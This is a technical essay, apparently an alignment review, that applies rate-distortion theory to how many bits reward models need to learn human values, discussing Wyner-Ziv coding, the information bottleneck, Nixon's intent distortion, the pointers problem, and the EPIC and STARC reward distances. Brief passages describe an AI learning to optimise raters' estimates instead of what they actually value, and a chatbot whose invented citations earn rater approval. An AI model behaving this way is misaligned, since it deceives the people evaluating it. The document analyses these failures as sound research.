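
On any of these estimates, the model could memorise every label, including the mistakes.

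A reward model large enough to store its training labels may still be too small to represent all of human judgement, because the labels sample only a tiny part of it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in, which risks reducing complex, culturally situated concepts to binary choices. A capacity of two billion bits would be too small for an arbitrary smooth function of 14 features but far more than enough for a simple rule. Without an estimate of how complex human judgement is, we cannot tell from the capacity figure whether the model is large enough.

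### What the receiver already knows

A small example shows how much side information, such as what a language model learned before any labelling, can save.

Suppose a sender must transmit a person's answers to three questions, which are yes, yes and no. The receiver already has a guess that is wrong on at most one answer, but the sender does not know the guess. Sending all three answers takes 3 bits, but the sender can use only 2 by reporting whether the first two answers are the same and whether the last two are the same. Here the message is "same, different", which fits only yes-yes-no and no-no-yes. These differ on every question, so only one of them can be within one answer of the guess. If the guess was yes-no-no, the receiver correctly picks yes-yes-no.

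The message only has to identify the error in the guess, if there is one. With three questions there are four possibilities (no error, or an error on one of the three), which take 2 bits. With seven questions there are eight possibilities, so a similar code needs 3 bits instead of 7.

The saving depends on the guess being as good as the designer assumed. If the guess is no-no-no, which has two errors, the receiver picks no-no-yes and gets all three questions wrong, one more than if it had ignored the message.

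Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv extended this idea to lossy compression in 1976. If X is the source, Y is the side information and U is a description that the encoder makes from X alone, the lowest rate for long blocks is

R(D) = the minimum of I(X;U) − I(Y;U),

over all descriptions from which the decoder, using Y as well, can reconstruct X with an expected distortion of at most D. The second term is the part of the description that the decoder could have predicted. For Gaussian sources with squared error, the encoder loses nothing by not seeing Y. Take the earlier aspect of people's values that had a variance of 4. Cutting its error to 0.25 normally takes 2 bits, but if the decoder can already predict it with an error of 1, it takes only 1 bit. For yes-or-no questions, an encoder that cannot see Y generally needs somewhat more bits than one that can.

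Pretraining can serve as Y. If a language model can already judge responses according to any of a million sets of values, about 20 bits can identify the intended set, however long its full description would be. Like the encoder, raters do not know what the model has learned, but they answer the comparisons the developer shows them rather than design an efficient code. If the model can already predict an answer with 95% confidence, that answer supplies at most 0.29 bits on average.

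Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on other tasks in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and its conditional complexity as that length when the program can also use a pretrained model. These definitions adapt Vereshchagin and Vitányi's individual rate-distortion curves, with the score in place of distortion.

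Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones. The shortest they found contained a compressed prompt, longer ones contained training examples, and the longest contained changes to the model's parameters. On grade-school mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without one of these programs. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. These gains depended on pretraining. The best score for a smaller model, Olmo3-7B, was 67.6% with pretraining and 1.1% when its parameters started out random.

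Another model, SmolLM3, reached its best mathematics score only with programs of about 6 gigabytes, although shorter ones may exist. A program's length also doesn't measure the work of finding it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could use many examples to search for a good 545-byte program, so 545 bytes of labels might not have been enough to find it. Their tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction-following, where success is easier to define than it is for human values.

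### A memory bound for personal agents

Gan, Gong and Liu (2026), in *Harness Evolution as Learning*, study a case where the space for a user's values really is small. A personal agent often runs on a language model that its owner cannot retrain, so it keeps notes about the user in a harness, the software that manages the model's memory and tools. Suppose the notes consist of L statements of at most b bits each, and the user has d independent yes-or-no preferences, each equally likely to go either way. The average error is then at least

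h⁻¹(1 − Lb/d), when Lb is at most d,

where h⁻¹ gives the error rate, between 0 and one half, that has a particular binary entropy. The proof repeats the argument for the coin, with the notes as the description. Twenty statements of 25 bits hold 500 bits, which for 1,000 preferences gives the same 11% floor as before.

The bound did not limit performance in their own experiments. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 had to follow eight preferences, such as signing text messages with the user's first name. Eight bits would in principle be enough to record eight yes-or-no preferences. The agent violated the applicable preferences about 77% of the time with no notes and 20% with ten statements. With 20 to 150 statements, the rate rose to between 25% and 27%, although every statement concerned a relevant preference.

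Gan and colleagues suggest that longer notes spread a fixed amount of feedback over more statements, so more of them are wrong. The experiment does not test this directly, because the statements all came from a pool the researchers had collected beforehand, and the longer notes repeated some of them. The model may instead have followed a long list less reliably. In another test, the researchers told the agent exactly how to add a character-count checksum to each message, and it still failed half the time. More memory would not have helped with this, but the failure rate fell to 17% when the harness computed the checksum for the agent.

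### How complex are human values?

Side information also helps to explain a long-running dispute. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines someone who wants to save their mother from a burning building but wishes only for her to be farther from its centre. Throwing her out of the building would satisfy the wish. If the wish also required her to survive, she could still be horribly burned. Yudkowsky argues that a complete description of the judgements that rule out such outcomes is finite but not small.

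*Complexity of value* argues that human values contain many independent facts, that no simple principle generates them, and that leaving out a small part can destroy most of the value. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification might achieve none of what people wanted. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly.

The case for the second part includes a counting argument that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. The true fraction is below 1 in 10²³, because saving 10 bytes means saving 80 bits. But this applies to strings chosen at random. English prose compresses well because it has patterns, and the dispute is partly about whether values have patterns too. The thesis also doesn't imply that reward models are too small. A model with a capacity of 2.2 billion bits could hold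 about 270,000 specifications of 1,000 bytes each, though that length is only an illustration.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett replies to the broader argument. He separates three problems: getting an AI to understand human values, obtaining a function that reliably distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, and getting an AI to care about that function. He argues that MIRI researchers had expected the second problem to be hard, and that GPT-4 was already close to solving it at the level of an average person, because it usually gave sensible answers when asked whether an outcome was good. In his view, the complexity of value shows only that an AI must learn values instead of having a programmer write them down.

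Yudkowsky later added a note to his essay saying that its point had always been how much information must go into what an AI wants, not whether an AI could understand values. Barnett also quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who recalls people arguing that an AI could of course learn about values by reading, and that the hard part would be making it care.

These views are largely compatible, because values could take many bits to describe from scratch but very few to describe to a model that already represents them. *Complexity of value* allows for this, since its thesis concerns an AI that must be complete without further data from humans. The disagreement is about whether the short description picks out the right values. A function that matches an average person's answers may still differ from what people would want on full reflection, and a system that can report good judgements may not act on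 them.

A LessWrong post, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, argues that people's values are learnable only because evolution compressed human motivation into a few channels. It uses a formula by Abbeel and Ng for learning a reward from expert demonstrations. The number of demonstrations is

m ≥ [2k / (ε²(1 − γ)²)] · ln(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features in the reward, ε is the acceptable error, δ is the chance of failure, and γ sets how far ahead the expert plans. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a horizon of about 100 steps (γ = 0.99), 10 features take about 120 million demonstrations and 1,000 features take about 21 billion.

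The post treats these numbers as what learning requires, but Abbeel and Ng proved only that they are sufficient, so fewer might do. Shortening the planning horizon from 100 steps to 10 also cuts both numbers to a hundredth. As further evidence, the post cites Luo and colleagues, who found that most of the useful components in their reward model were among the first 40 of 2,048.

One commenter objects that a single direction inside a model is not a short description of goodness. The model probably also has a direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one 16-bit number. The number is useful only to a receiver that already has the concept, so the rest of the network serves as side information. A commenter also doubts that evolution's bottleneck limits the complexity of values, because a brain with simple built-in rewards can learn complicated values from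 a complicated life.

The post proposes testing whether predictions of a person's choices stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons, as they should if values have about ten dimensions. This result would be useful to developers because it would mean a model could learn how one person differs from others with little data. But it would not measure how many bits it takes to describe the ten dimensions themselves.

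## Can distortion be measured by meaning or intent?

Distortion can be measured by meaning, but only after someone has specified what the meaning is. Information theorists have built several distortion measures that count errors of meaning instead of errors in the signal. Each requires someone to specify which distinctions matter to people, which is what a designer of reward models would most like to get from it. In a 2026 theory, Anthony Nixon tries to derive meanings from the limits of an agent's memory instead. The theory's central number does not depend on which distinctions matter, so that number cannot help to choose between them.

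Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, deliberately left out meaning, writing that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". This is reasonable for a telegraph company, since "sell" and "hold" both have four letters and cost the same to send, even if confusing them would ruin the client. Lossless codes can be designed without considering meaning because every message arrives intact. With a lossy code, someone must decide which errors to allow.

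### A hidden meaning behind the signal

Liu, Zhang and Poor (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Characterizing Semantic Information*, treat meaning as a hidden variable. The source is a pair (S, X), where S might be what a photograph shows and X the photograph itself. The encoder sees only X. The decoder produces a guess Ŝ at the meaning and a reconstruction X̂ of the signal, and each has its own distortion measure. The lowest rate for long blocks is

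R(Dₛ, Dₐ) = the minimum of I(X; Ŝ, X̂),

over all random mappings that keep the average error in meaning within Dₛ and the average error in appearance within Dₐ. Because the encoder cannot see S, this is a form of remote source coding, and as with noisy labels there can be an error floor that no number of bits will lower.

In one of their cases, S is one of two equally likely meanings, and X is a number drawn from a bell curve centered at +A for one meaning and −A for the other. If A equals one standard deviation, the best guess of S from X is wrong 15.9% of the time. One bit recording whether X is positive is enough to achieve that error rate, while reproducing X exactly would take infinitely many bits.

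If S and X are single Gaussian numbers, one description serves both purposes, because a reconstruction of either is a rescaled reconstruction of the other. The stricter requirement then sets the rate. With several signals, the two aims can conflict. Suppose X consists of four reports of a hidden quantity with variance 1, each with independent noise of variance 1, and 3 bits are available to describe them. Using the bits to reproduce the reports leaves a squared error of 2.1 in the reports and 0.28 in the hidden quantity. Using them all to estimate the hidden quantity raises the error in the reports to 3.1 and lowers the error in the hidden quantity to 0.21, close to the minimum of 0.20 achievable from the reports.

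The modeller has to supply both distortion measures and the joint probabilities of S and X. Liu and colleagues use "semantic information" to mean whatever a chosen inference task requires, and they say that a universal account "still appears elusive". A longer version of the work, *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2022), calls the result the "semantic rate-distortion function", which sounds more general than it is. An overview, *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), also describes the relation between state and observation as known. For a reward model, S would be the true reward and X the labels, and nobody can measure how the two are related.

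### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) begin *The information bottleneck method* by objecting that an arbitrary choice of distortion function is "an arbitrary feature selection". In their example, a transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the recording and keeps all the words, but it discards the speaker's voice.

Their solution is to choose a relevant variable Y instead of a distortion measure. For speech, Y could be the transcript or the speaker's identity. The method then compresses X into a description T by minimising

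I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y),

where β (not the KL penalty or the attention multiplier of earlier sections) says how much a bit about Y is worth. At β = 0 everything merges into one description, and a larger β preserves finer distinctions. The best code satisfies

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) · e^(−β · D(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t))).

This is step 2 of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm with a KL divergence as the distortion. The divergence measures how much replacing x with t worsens predictions of Y. Tishby and colleagues derived this measure from the objective rather than assuming it. It changes as the code changes, because p(y|t) depends on which signals share the description t. Tishby and colleagues therefore call their method a generalisation of rate-distortion theory, although *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (2020) calls it a special case.

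Suppose there are four equally likely responses to a medical question, and Y is whether a doctor would approve. The doctor approves the first two 90% of the time and the last two 10% of the time. Identifying the response takes 2 bits. A description that merges the first two and merges the last two takes 1 bit, and it keeps all 0.53 bits of information the response carries about approval. If Y is instead whether a patient would find the response friendly, with chances of 90%, 10%, 90% and 10% for the four responses, the best one-bit description merges the first with the third and the second with the fourth. The earlier grouping would keep no information about friendliness.

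Dong and colleagues calculate an embedding loss for reward models that is the same measure, with a pair of responses as X and an annotator's choice as Y. Anything that helps predict the choice then counts as relevant, including a preference for long answers. Liu and Shukla study reward models with an added bottleneck, where preference data also determines what is relevant.

The relevant variable must also be observable, because the method needs the joint probabilities of X and Y. Tishby and colleagues take these probabilities as given and leave the problem of collecting enough data to other work. The method can therefore use transcripts, which a typist can produce, but not judgements made on full reflection, because no one can produce a sample of them.

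### Realistic reconstructions

Images compressed to very few bits with the lowest possible squared error come out blurred, because a blur is close to the average of many sharp images. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, therefore add a requirement that the reconstructions look like real data:

The rate-distortion-perception function R(D, P) is the minimum mutual information I(X; X̂) between a source X and its reconstruction X̂, given that the expected distortion is at most D and the divergence between the distributions of X and X̂ is at most P.

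If P is zero, the reconstructions have the same distribution as the originals, which Blau and Michaeli call perfect perceptual quality.

For the question that 90% of people answer with "yes", the ordinary optimal code uses 0.183 bits per answer at an error rate of 5%, and turns 47% of the "no" answers into "yes". If the decoder must also output "no" 10% of the time, at the same error rate, the code needs 0.223 bits but loses only 25% of the "no" answers. However, this requirement only constrains how often "no" appears, so a decoder that receives no bits can meet it by outputting "no" at random 10% of the time. It would then be wrong 18% of the time, compared with 10% for always outputting "yes", and would give the right answer for only one in ten of the people who said "no".

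Realism also changes which aspects of a person's values receive bits. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, report that for Gaussian sources every component gets a positive rate whenever the realism constraint has an effect. Under perfect realism, their formula for a single component with variance σ² simplifies to

D = 2σ² · [1 − √(1 − 2^(−2R))].

The table applies it to the four aspects from earlier, with 3 bits to divide between them.

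| Aspect | Variance | Bits, squared error only | Squared error left | Bits, with perfect realism | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.83 | 0.32 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Fourth | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Total | 5.29 | 3 | 0.79 | 3 | 0.93 |

The fourth aspect now gets a hundredth of a bit, yet its error has almost doubled. That hundredth of a bit reveals almost nothing about how much a particular person cares about the aspect, so the decoder has to fill in the missing variety at random, and a random guess has a larger error on average than guessing the mean. The reconstructed population looks as diverse as the real one, but the decoder often gives people views they do not hold.

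Blau and Michaeli prove that perfect realism requires at most twice the squared error at the same rate, and in this example the increase is 18%. They leave open which divergence best matches human perception. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Stavrou, Serra and Kountouris, 2026) covers many candidates, including KL divergence, total variation and Wasserstein distances. The modeller therefore has to choose a divergence as well as a distortion measure. A developer who stores only one set of values could use realism to check that those values resemble some plausible person's. This check would exclude a bizarre reward function, but it could accept one that reflects the wrong person's values.

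### Meanings from limited memory

In *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, Nixon (2026) argues that all the frameworks above take the list of possible meanings as given, and proposes deriving that list from how much an agent can remember.

Nixon treats classes of observation histories as an agent's space of meanings. The agent cannot see the true state of its environment, but at each step it receives an observation and takes an action. Its memory has m possible states, called nodes. Each observation moves it to a new node, and the current node sets the probabilities of its actions. A history is the sequence of observations so far. Two histories belong to the same class if, for every agent with at most m nodes, they lead to the same probabilities for all future observations. Increasing m adds agents for which two histories might lead to different probabilities,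 so classes can split as m grows but never merge.

Now let agent A have more memory than agent B, and let A send B a message of R bits at each step. Both sets of classes refer to the same histories, so each of B's classes consists of one or more of A's. A's intent after a given history has three parts: its beliefs about the hidden state, its action probabilities, and the reward it expects. The intent distortion adds up how far B is from A on each:

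d = distance between beliefs + distance between action probabilities + difference in expected reward.

The belief term is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The action term is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

One of Nixon's test cases is a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Suppose A is 85% sure the tiger is on the left and opens the right-hand door, while B thinks the chances are even and keeps listening. In the experiments, Nixon compares beliefs by summing the absolute differences in probability, which here gives 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7. The actions differ completely, which adds 1. If A also expects 0.2 more reward than B, the intent distortion is 0.7 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.9. The experiments omit the reward term and add 0.5 for different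 actions, so their measure would give 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2.

The critical rate is

R_crit = log₂(number of A's classes) − log₂(number of B's classes).

Nixon's argument that some distortion must remain at low rates uses the pigeonhole principle:

1. A message of R bits can take 2^R different values.
2. Suppose one of B's classes contains r of A's classes, and r is greater than 2^R.
3. B knows only its own class and the message. At least two of A's classes must therefore share a message, and B cannot tell them apart.
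4. If B is in this class with probability π, Nixon puts the chance of confusion at π · (1 − 2^R/r) or more. Each confusion costs at least c, the smallest intent distortion between any two of A's classes that B merges.

The average distortion is then at least π · (1 − 2^R/r) · c. Nixon's theorem states a lower bound of c, but the proof supports only this smaller bound. Step 4 also requires A's classes within B's class to be equally likely. If one of them accounts for 99% of cases, B can always guess that one and be wrong only 1% of the time, however large r is. The distortion is still above zero, but it may be too small to matter.

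### Nixon's experiments

The main experiment uses Chain5, an environment with five hidden states, two actions and five observations. Agent A has 16 memory nodes and 781 classes, while agent B has one node and 289 classes. A has 2.7 times as many classes as B, so the critical rate is 1.43 bits per step. Nixon found that distortion dropped sharply near that rate.

There are 781 histories of up to four observations (1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625), so A does not merge any of them. B has one node, and an agent with one node has no memory. With two nodes, B would have 774 classes and the critical rate would fall to 0.01 bits, so nearly the whole gap in Chain5 is between having no memory and having the smallest possible memory.

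Counting classes also ignores how often each one occurs. If B knows its own class, B can use that class as side information, as in Wyner-Ziv coding. On long blocks, A then needs a rate equal to the average uncertainty about A's class once B's class is known. Nixon proves this for classes that are independent from one step to the next and gives a less complete argument for other cases.

| How the required rate is calculated (Chain5) | Bits per step |
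|---|---|
| Counting classes | 1.43 |
| Average uncertainty, agents acting at random | 0.29 |
| Average uncertainty, agents acting nearly optimally | 0.08 |

Nixon's headline figure, that structured behaviour can lower the rate by a factor of up to 19, comes from comparing the last row with the first. The last two rows use the same formula and differ by a factor of 3.6, which Nixon also reports. The table also shows that a good block code could work at 0.29 bits for Chain5, so 1.43 bits is not a true minimum. It would be if every class were equally common, but the real frequencies are very uneven.

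That lower rate depends on B knowing which of its 289 classes it is in. An agent with one node cannot know this, because it forgets each observation as soon as the next one arrives. The classes describe how the agent's future may differ, and that future can depend on things the agent does not remember. A proof that some error must remain still holds if B is given too much knowledge, but the rates of 0.29 and 0.08 bits then look optimistic.

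Another test tightened the permitted distortion as the histories grew longer. For histories of up to two, three, four and five observations, the codes needed 5, 8, 10 and 12 bits per step, while the critical rates were only 0.43, 0.79, 1.43 and 2.29. The codes used exactly as many whole bits as it takes to give each of the 31, 156, 781 and 3,906 possible histories its own number, so under this stricter standard they did no better than sending the whole history.

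In RockSample, a standard test problem in which a robot checks rocks before collecting them, A had 40 classes and B had 7. The distortion stayed above 0.73 until the rate passed the critical rate, then fell to 0.52. Giving B a second memory node reduced the lowest distortion to 0.17, and a third reduced it to 0.11. Adding memory to the receiver reduced distortion much more than passing the critical rate did.

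### Does the critical rate apply to reward models?

Nixon presents human feedback as a special case in which the AI is the sender, with more memory, and the human is the receiver. Nixon calls the critical rate an "RLHF feedback floor" and says it sets a minimum number of comparisons. But in RLHF the labels go from the human to the model. If the human has the coarser classes, the model's class already determines the human's class, so the human has nothing to add. In Chain5, the agent with 289 classes would need zero bits to tell the agent with 781 classes which of the 289 it was in. The critical rate is also zero when the two agents have equal memory.

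A floor remains when a human teaches a more capable model, but it comes from uncertainty about values, not from a difference in memory. The model may know exactly what situation it is in without knowing what the human wants it to do. Cao derives this kind of floor.

The critical rate also doesn't measure the information missing from the labels when raters fail to notice a flaw. Nixon's theory seems better suited to the opposite task, in which a capable AI has to explain to a human supervisor what it has noticed.

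Even for that task, nobody knows how many classes a real system has, as Nixon says. Nixon suggests estimating the number by testing which contexts a model treats differently, but in the worst case the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of memory nodes. If a language model merged no histories, like the larger agent in Chain5, its classes would be all the possible texts. Naming one text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 15,600 bits, though most of the differences between those texts would not matter to anyone.

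The most serious problem for reward models is that the critical rate depends only on the number of classes. Changing how much beliefs, actions and rewards count towards the distortion does not change the rate. Nixon regards this as a strength, because the result does not depend on how anyone measures fidelity. But it means that a distinction between two greetings counts as much as one between a safe and a fatal dose. The height of the floor does depend on the distortion measure, through c, but c is the smallest gap between any two merged classes, so the least important distinction sets it.

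Nixon proposes fixing this by merging any classes that call for the same best action and have nearly the same expected reward. The count would then include only distinctions that matter, but merging the classes would require knowing the reward function.

### The circularity objection

Again, to say how bad it is to lose part of what a person values, we need to know how much that part matters to them, which is itself a fact about their values. In the example with four aspects, giving the fourth a weight of 100 moved it from no bits to a tie for the largest share. To justify that weight, we would already need to know how much the person cares about the fourth aspect, which is one of the things the reward model was supposed to learn.

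The objection is slightly overstated, because we can define a distortion measure without knowing which values are the real ones. A distortion measure is a rule for comparing any original with any reconstruction, and we can write down squared error without knowing which number we will compress. Similarly, we can define distortion as the true reward lost by acting on the wrong reward function, with each possible set of values determining its own weights. We still need the true reward to test a finished reward model, though, and we need a prior over reward functions to calculate a rate-distortion curve, so much of our uncertainty about the distortion measure becomes uncertainty about that prior.

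A developer could instead learn the measure by asking people which mistakes are worse. This is promising because a measure can be much simpler than the values it applies to. Weighting the four aspects takes only three relative weights for the whole population, while each person's values are four separate numbers. Three weights are few enough that a developer could pay people to deliberate carefully about them.

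The weights may not have to be very accurate either. Suppose the correct weight for the fourth aspect is 100. The best division of 3 bits gives a total weighted error of 2.14. A designer who uses a weight of 50 gets 2.25, which is 5% worse. A designer who uses a weight of 1 gets 4.75, more than twice the minimum. So a rough measure can be nearly as good as the right one for average error, as long as it does not give far too little weight to something important. But the people who supply the weights may well overlook the same things as the people who supply the labels.

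Nixon bases the distortion measure on the receiver's limits, which avoids asking anyone what is important. But what people can distinguish is a poor guide to what they care about. A patient may be unable to tell two white pills apart and still care very much which one is in the bottle. Nixon's intent distortion also depends on values, because one of its three parts is expected reward, and the reward function is part of the description of the environment.

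### The pointers problem

The replies so far assume that a person's true reward and a model's score are functions of the same things, so that someone could in principle compare them. John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), argues that they may not be. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which nobody observes directly. These are latent variables, meaning quantities that a person infers from what they see and hear, using their own model of the world. Yet people want the real thing, not just the appearance of it or the belief that they have it.

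Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a similar world without it. In another world the person sees mass graves on the news and ranks it low. From these answers the AI could learn that the person objects to news about mass killing rather than to the killing itself. *The pointers problem distilled*, a summary of the argument, concludes that any AI relying only on preference rankings will optimise people's estimates of how well the world satisfies their values.

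This makes it harder to learn a distortion measure from behaviour. Wentworth points out that even a perfectly rational person's choices depend only on that person's estimates. Those choices reveal nothing about how much the person cares about things the choices cannot affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet.

In Liu and colleagues' framework, the hidden meaning S has a known statistical relation to the signal. Some latent variables have no such relation, because nothing in the world corresponds to them. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts this person's world model will make bad predictions, but a better model will contain nothing for the value to refer to. The distortion between "the ghosts are happy" and any actual state of the world is therefore undefined, not merely unknown.

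Ghosts are an extreme case, and someone who stops believing in them would probably keep most of their other values. Wentworth accepts that many latent variables refer to something real. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs all over the world, and an alien with a very different world model could still find it and learn to predict it. It should be possible to compare what a person and a machine mean by such concepts, although Wentworth says we lack a good general account of what makes the two meanings correspond.

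For example, suppose that half of a chatbot's answers cite real papers and half cite invented ones, that the two kinds look alike, and that raters approve of both 80% of the time. If the relevant variable Y is the rater's approval, the information bottleneck merges the two kinds without losing any information about Y, because both lead to the same predictions. If Y is whether the cited paper exists, merging them loses a full bit. Raters do care whether the paper exists, but their approval carries no information about it. A developer can fix this by paying someone to look up the references, but there is no similar way to look up what people would want on full reflection.

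## Can distortion be measured by the harm of optimising the wrong reward?

We can measure a reward model's error by its regret, which is the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. For small, fully specified environments, researchers have found distances between reward functions that bound the worst-case regret from above and below. But calculating these distances requires the true reward, so they are more useful for proofs and laboratory experiments than for checking a finished reward model.

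### Paying only for distinctions that change a decision

Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, use regret as the distortion in a rate-distortion problem. As in the earlier example of an agent in an unknown environment, the source is the designer's prior over environments, but here the reconstruction is a single action. The distortion is the squared difference between the average reward of the best action and that of the chosen one. With this measure,

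R(0) = I(A*; E),

where E is the environment and A* is the best action in it. The agent therefore needs at most H(A*) bits to act perfectly. In *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021), the same authors point out that identifying the environment itself takes H(E) bits, which can be infinite.

Suppose a chatbot must choose between two responses. Each is equally likely to be better, and the gap between them is equally likely to be 1 point or 9 points. The user also has 1,000 independent yes-or-no preferences that have no bearing on this choice. A full description of these preferences and the two responses' ranking and gap takes 1,002 bits, but choosing with zero regret takes only 1 bit, which identifies the better response. The size of the gap doesn't need to be encoded because it never changes which response is better.

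The gap does matter when less than one bit is available. With half a bit per decision and plain regret as the distortion, the best code for long blocks picks the wrong response in 36% of the small-gap cases and 0.6% of the large-gap cases. Its average regret is 0.21 points, compared with 0.55 points for a code that makes mistakes equally often in both cases and is wrong 11% of the time. The reward determines how much each mistake counts, but the designer still needs a prior over rewards, so the circularity objection still applies.

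Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, apply the idea to agents whose actions have delayed consequences. They imagine an environment of N small tasks, in which the nth task gives a reward of at most 1/n, and suggest that an agent could ignore the later tasks because they contribute so little. But an agent can safely ignore many minor considerations only if they are also minor in total, which is doubtful for these rewards. With 1,000 tasks, the last 900 account for 31% of the maximum total. If the nth task gave at most 1/n², they would account for about half a percent.

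*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) simulates an agent choosing among three actions with expected rewards of −1, 0 and 1, with some uncertainty about each. As the penalty for using information increased, the agent stopped using the worst action, then the middle one, until it always chose the best. At still higher penalties, it chose at random. Random choice cannot be optimal here, because always choosing the best action also uses no information and earns 1 point more on average. The agent probably chose at random because the algorithm starts from random choice and runs for a fixed number of rounds.

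A distinction that needs no bits today may matter later, because the best action depends on which actions are available. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, so its regret is zero. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice. Policy training also keeps producing new responses, so developers have reason to compare whole reward functions and not only the choices those functions currently lead to.

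### Differences that should not count

In reinforcement learning theory, an agent takes an action at each step, moves to a new state and receives a reward. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is below 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A chatbot answering a single prompt is a simple case in which the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the episode then ends.

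A useful distance between reward functions should ignore differences that never affect which policy is best. Adding a constant to every reward is one such difference, and multiplying every reward by a positive number is another. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ is 0.5, and the potentials are 5 at the start, 8 at a halfway point and 0 at the finish. Going directly from start to finish adds 0.5 × 0 − 5 = −5. Going through the halfway point adds 0.5 × 8 − 5 = −1 on the first step and −8 on the second. The discount reduces the −8 to −4, so the total is again −5. The extra rewards always add up to minus the potential of the starting state, so no route gains an advantage.

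Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt counts as a large mistake under squared error, but it is potential shaping with a potential of −10 at that prompt. In RLHF, scaling the score is harmless only if the developer scales the KL penalty β by the same factor.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that a distance of this kind is a pseudometric, because it can be zero for two different functions.

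### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first replaces each reward r with

r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, drawn from distributions that the user chooses. Shaping changes the original reward and the expectation by opposite amounts, so it cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

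D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

For responses to one prompt, this is the correlation between two lists of scores. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Learned scores of 30, 20 and 10 have a distance of 0, and scores of 0, 1 and 2 have the maximum distance of 1. If the reward model overrates the second response, perhaps because it is longer, and gives scores of 1, 2 and 0, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5.

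Gleave and colleagues prove that for finite sets of states and actions, the regret of following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward is at most

16K · ‖r‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖r‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K must be large enough that neither reward's optimal policy ever makes any transition more than K times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution.

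This bound can be very loose. With 32 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 4,096. If γ is 0.95 and ‖r‖₂ is only 1, the bound then multiplies the distance D by about 1.3 million. With rewards between −1 and 1, it rules out the largest possible loss only when D is below about 0.00003.

The theorem gives no lower bound on regret, and Gleave and colleagues explain that no distance can provide one that holds in every environment. If the next state were random regardless of what the agent did, every policy would have the same expected return, so regret would be zero for any learned reward.

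EPIC also evaluates rewards on transitions that may be impossible in the training environment. Gleave and colleagues chose this because those transitions might become possible after deployment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is often inaccurate on inputs unlike its training data, which makes the EPIC distance inaccurate too.

### STARC

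Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, obtain bounds in both directions by fixing the environment. A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distance takes three steps:

1. Apply a linear transformation that removes potential shaping. It also averages each reward over the states an action might lead to, since a reward of 5 is worth the same in expectation as an even chance of 0 or 10.
2. Divide by the size of the result, which removes scaling.
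3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

For three responses to one prompt, the first step can be to subtract the average score from each score. True rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0 and −1, and learned scores of 1, 2 and 0 become 0, 1 and −1. Each resulting list, treated as a vector, has length √2. Once both are divided by that length, the distance between them is 1, on a scale where exactly opposite rewards are 2 apart.

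Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under reward functions r₁ and r₂, and let d be the distance between those functions. For every STARC distance there are positive constants U and L such that, for any r₁ and r₂:

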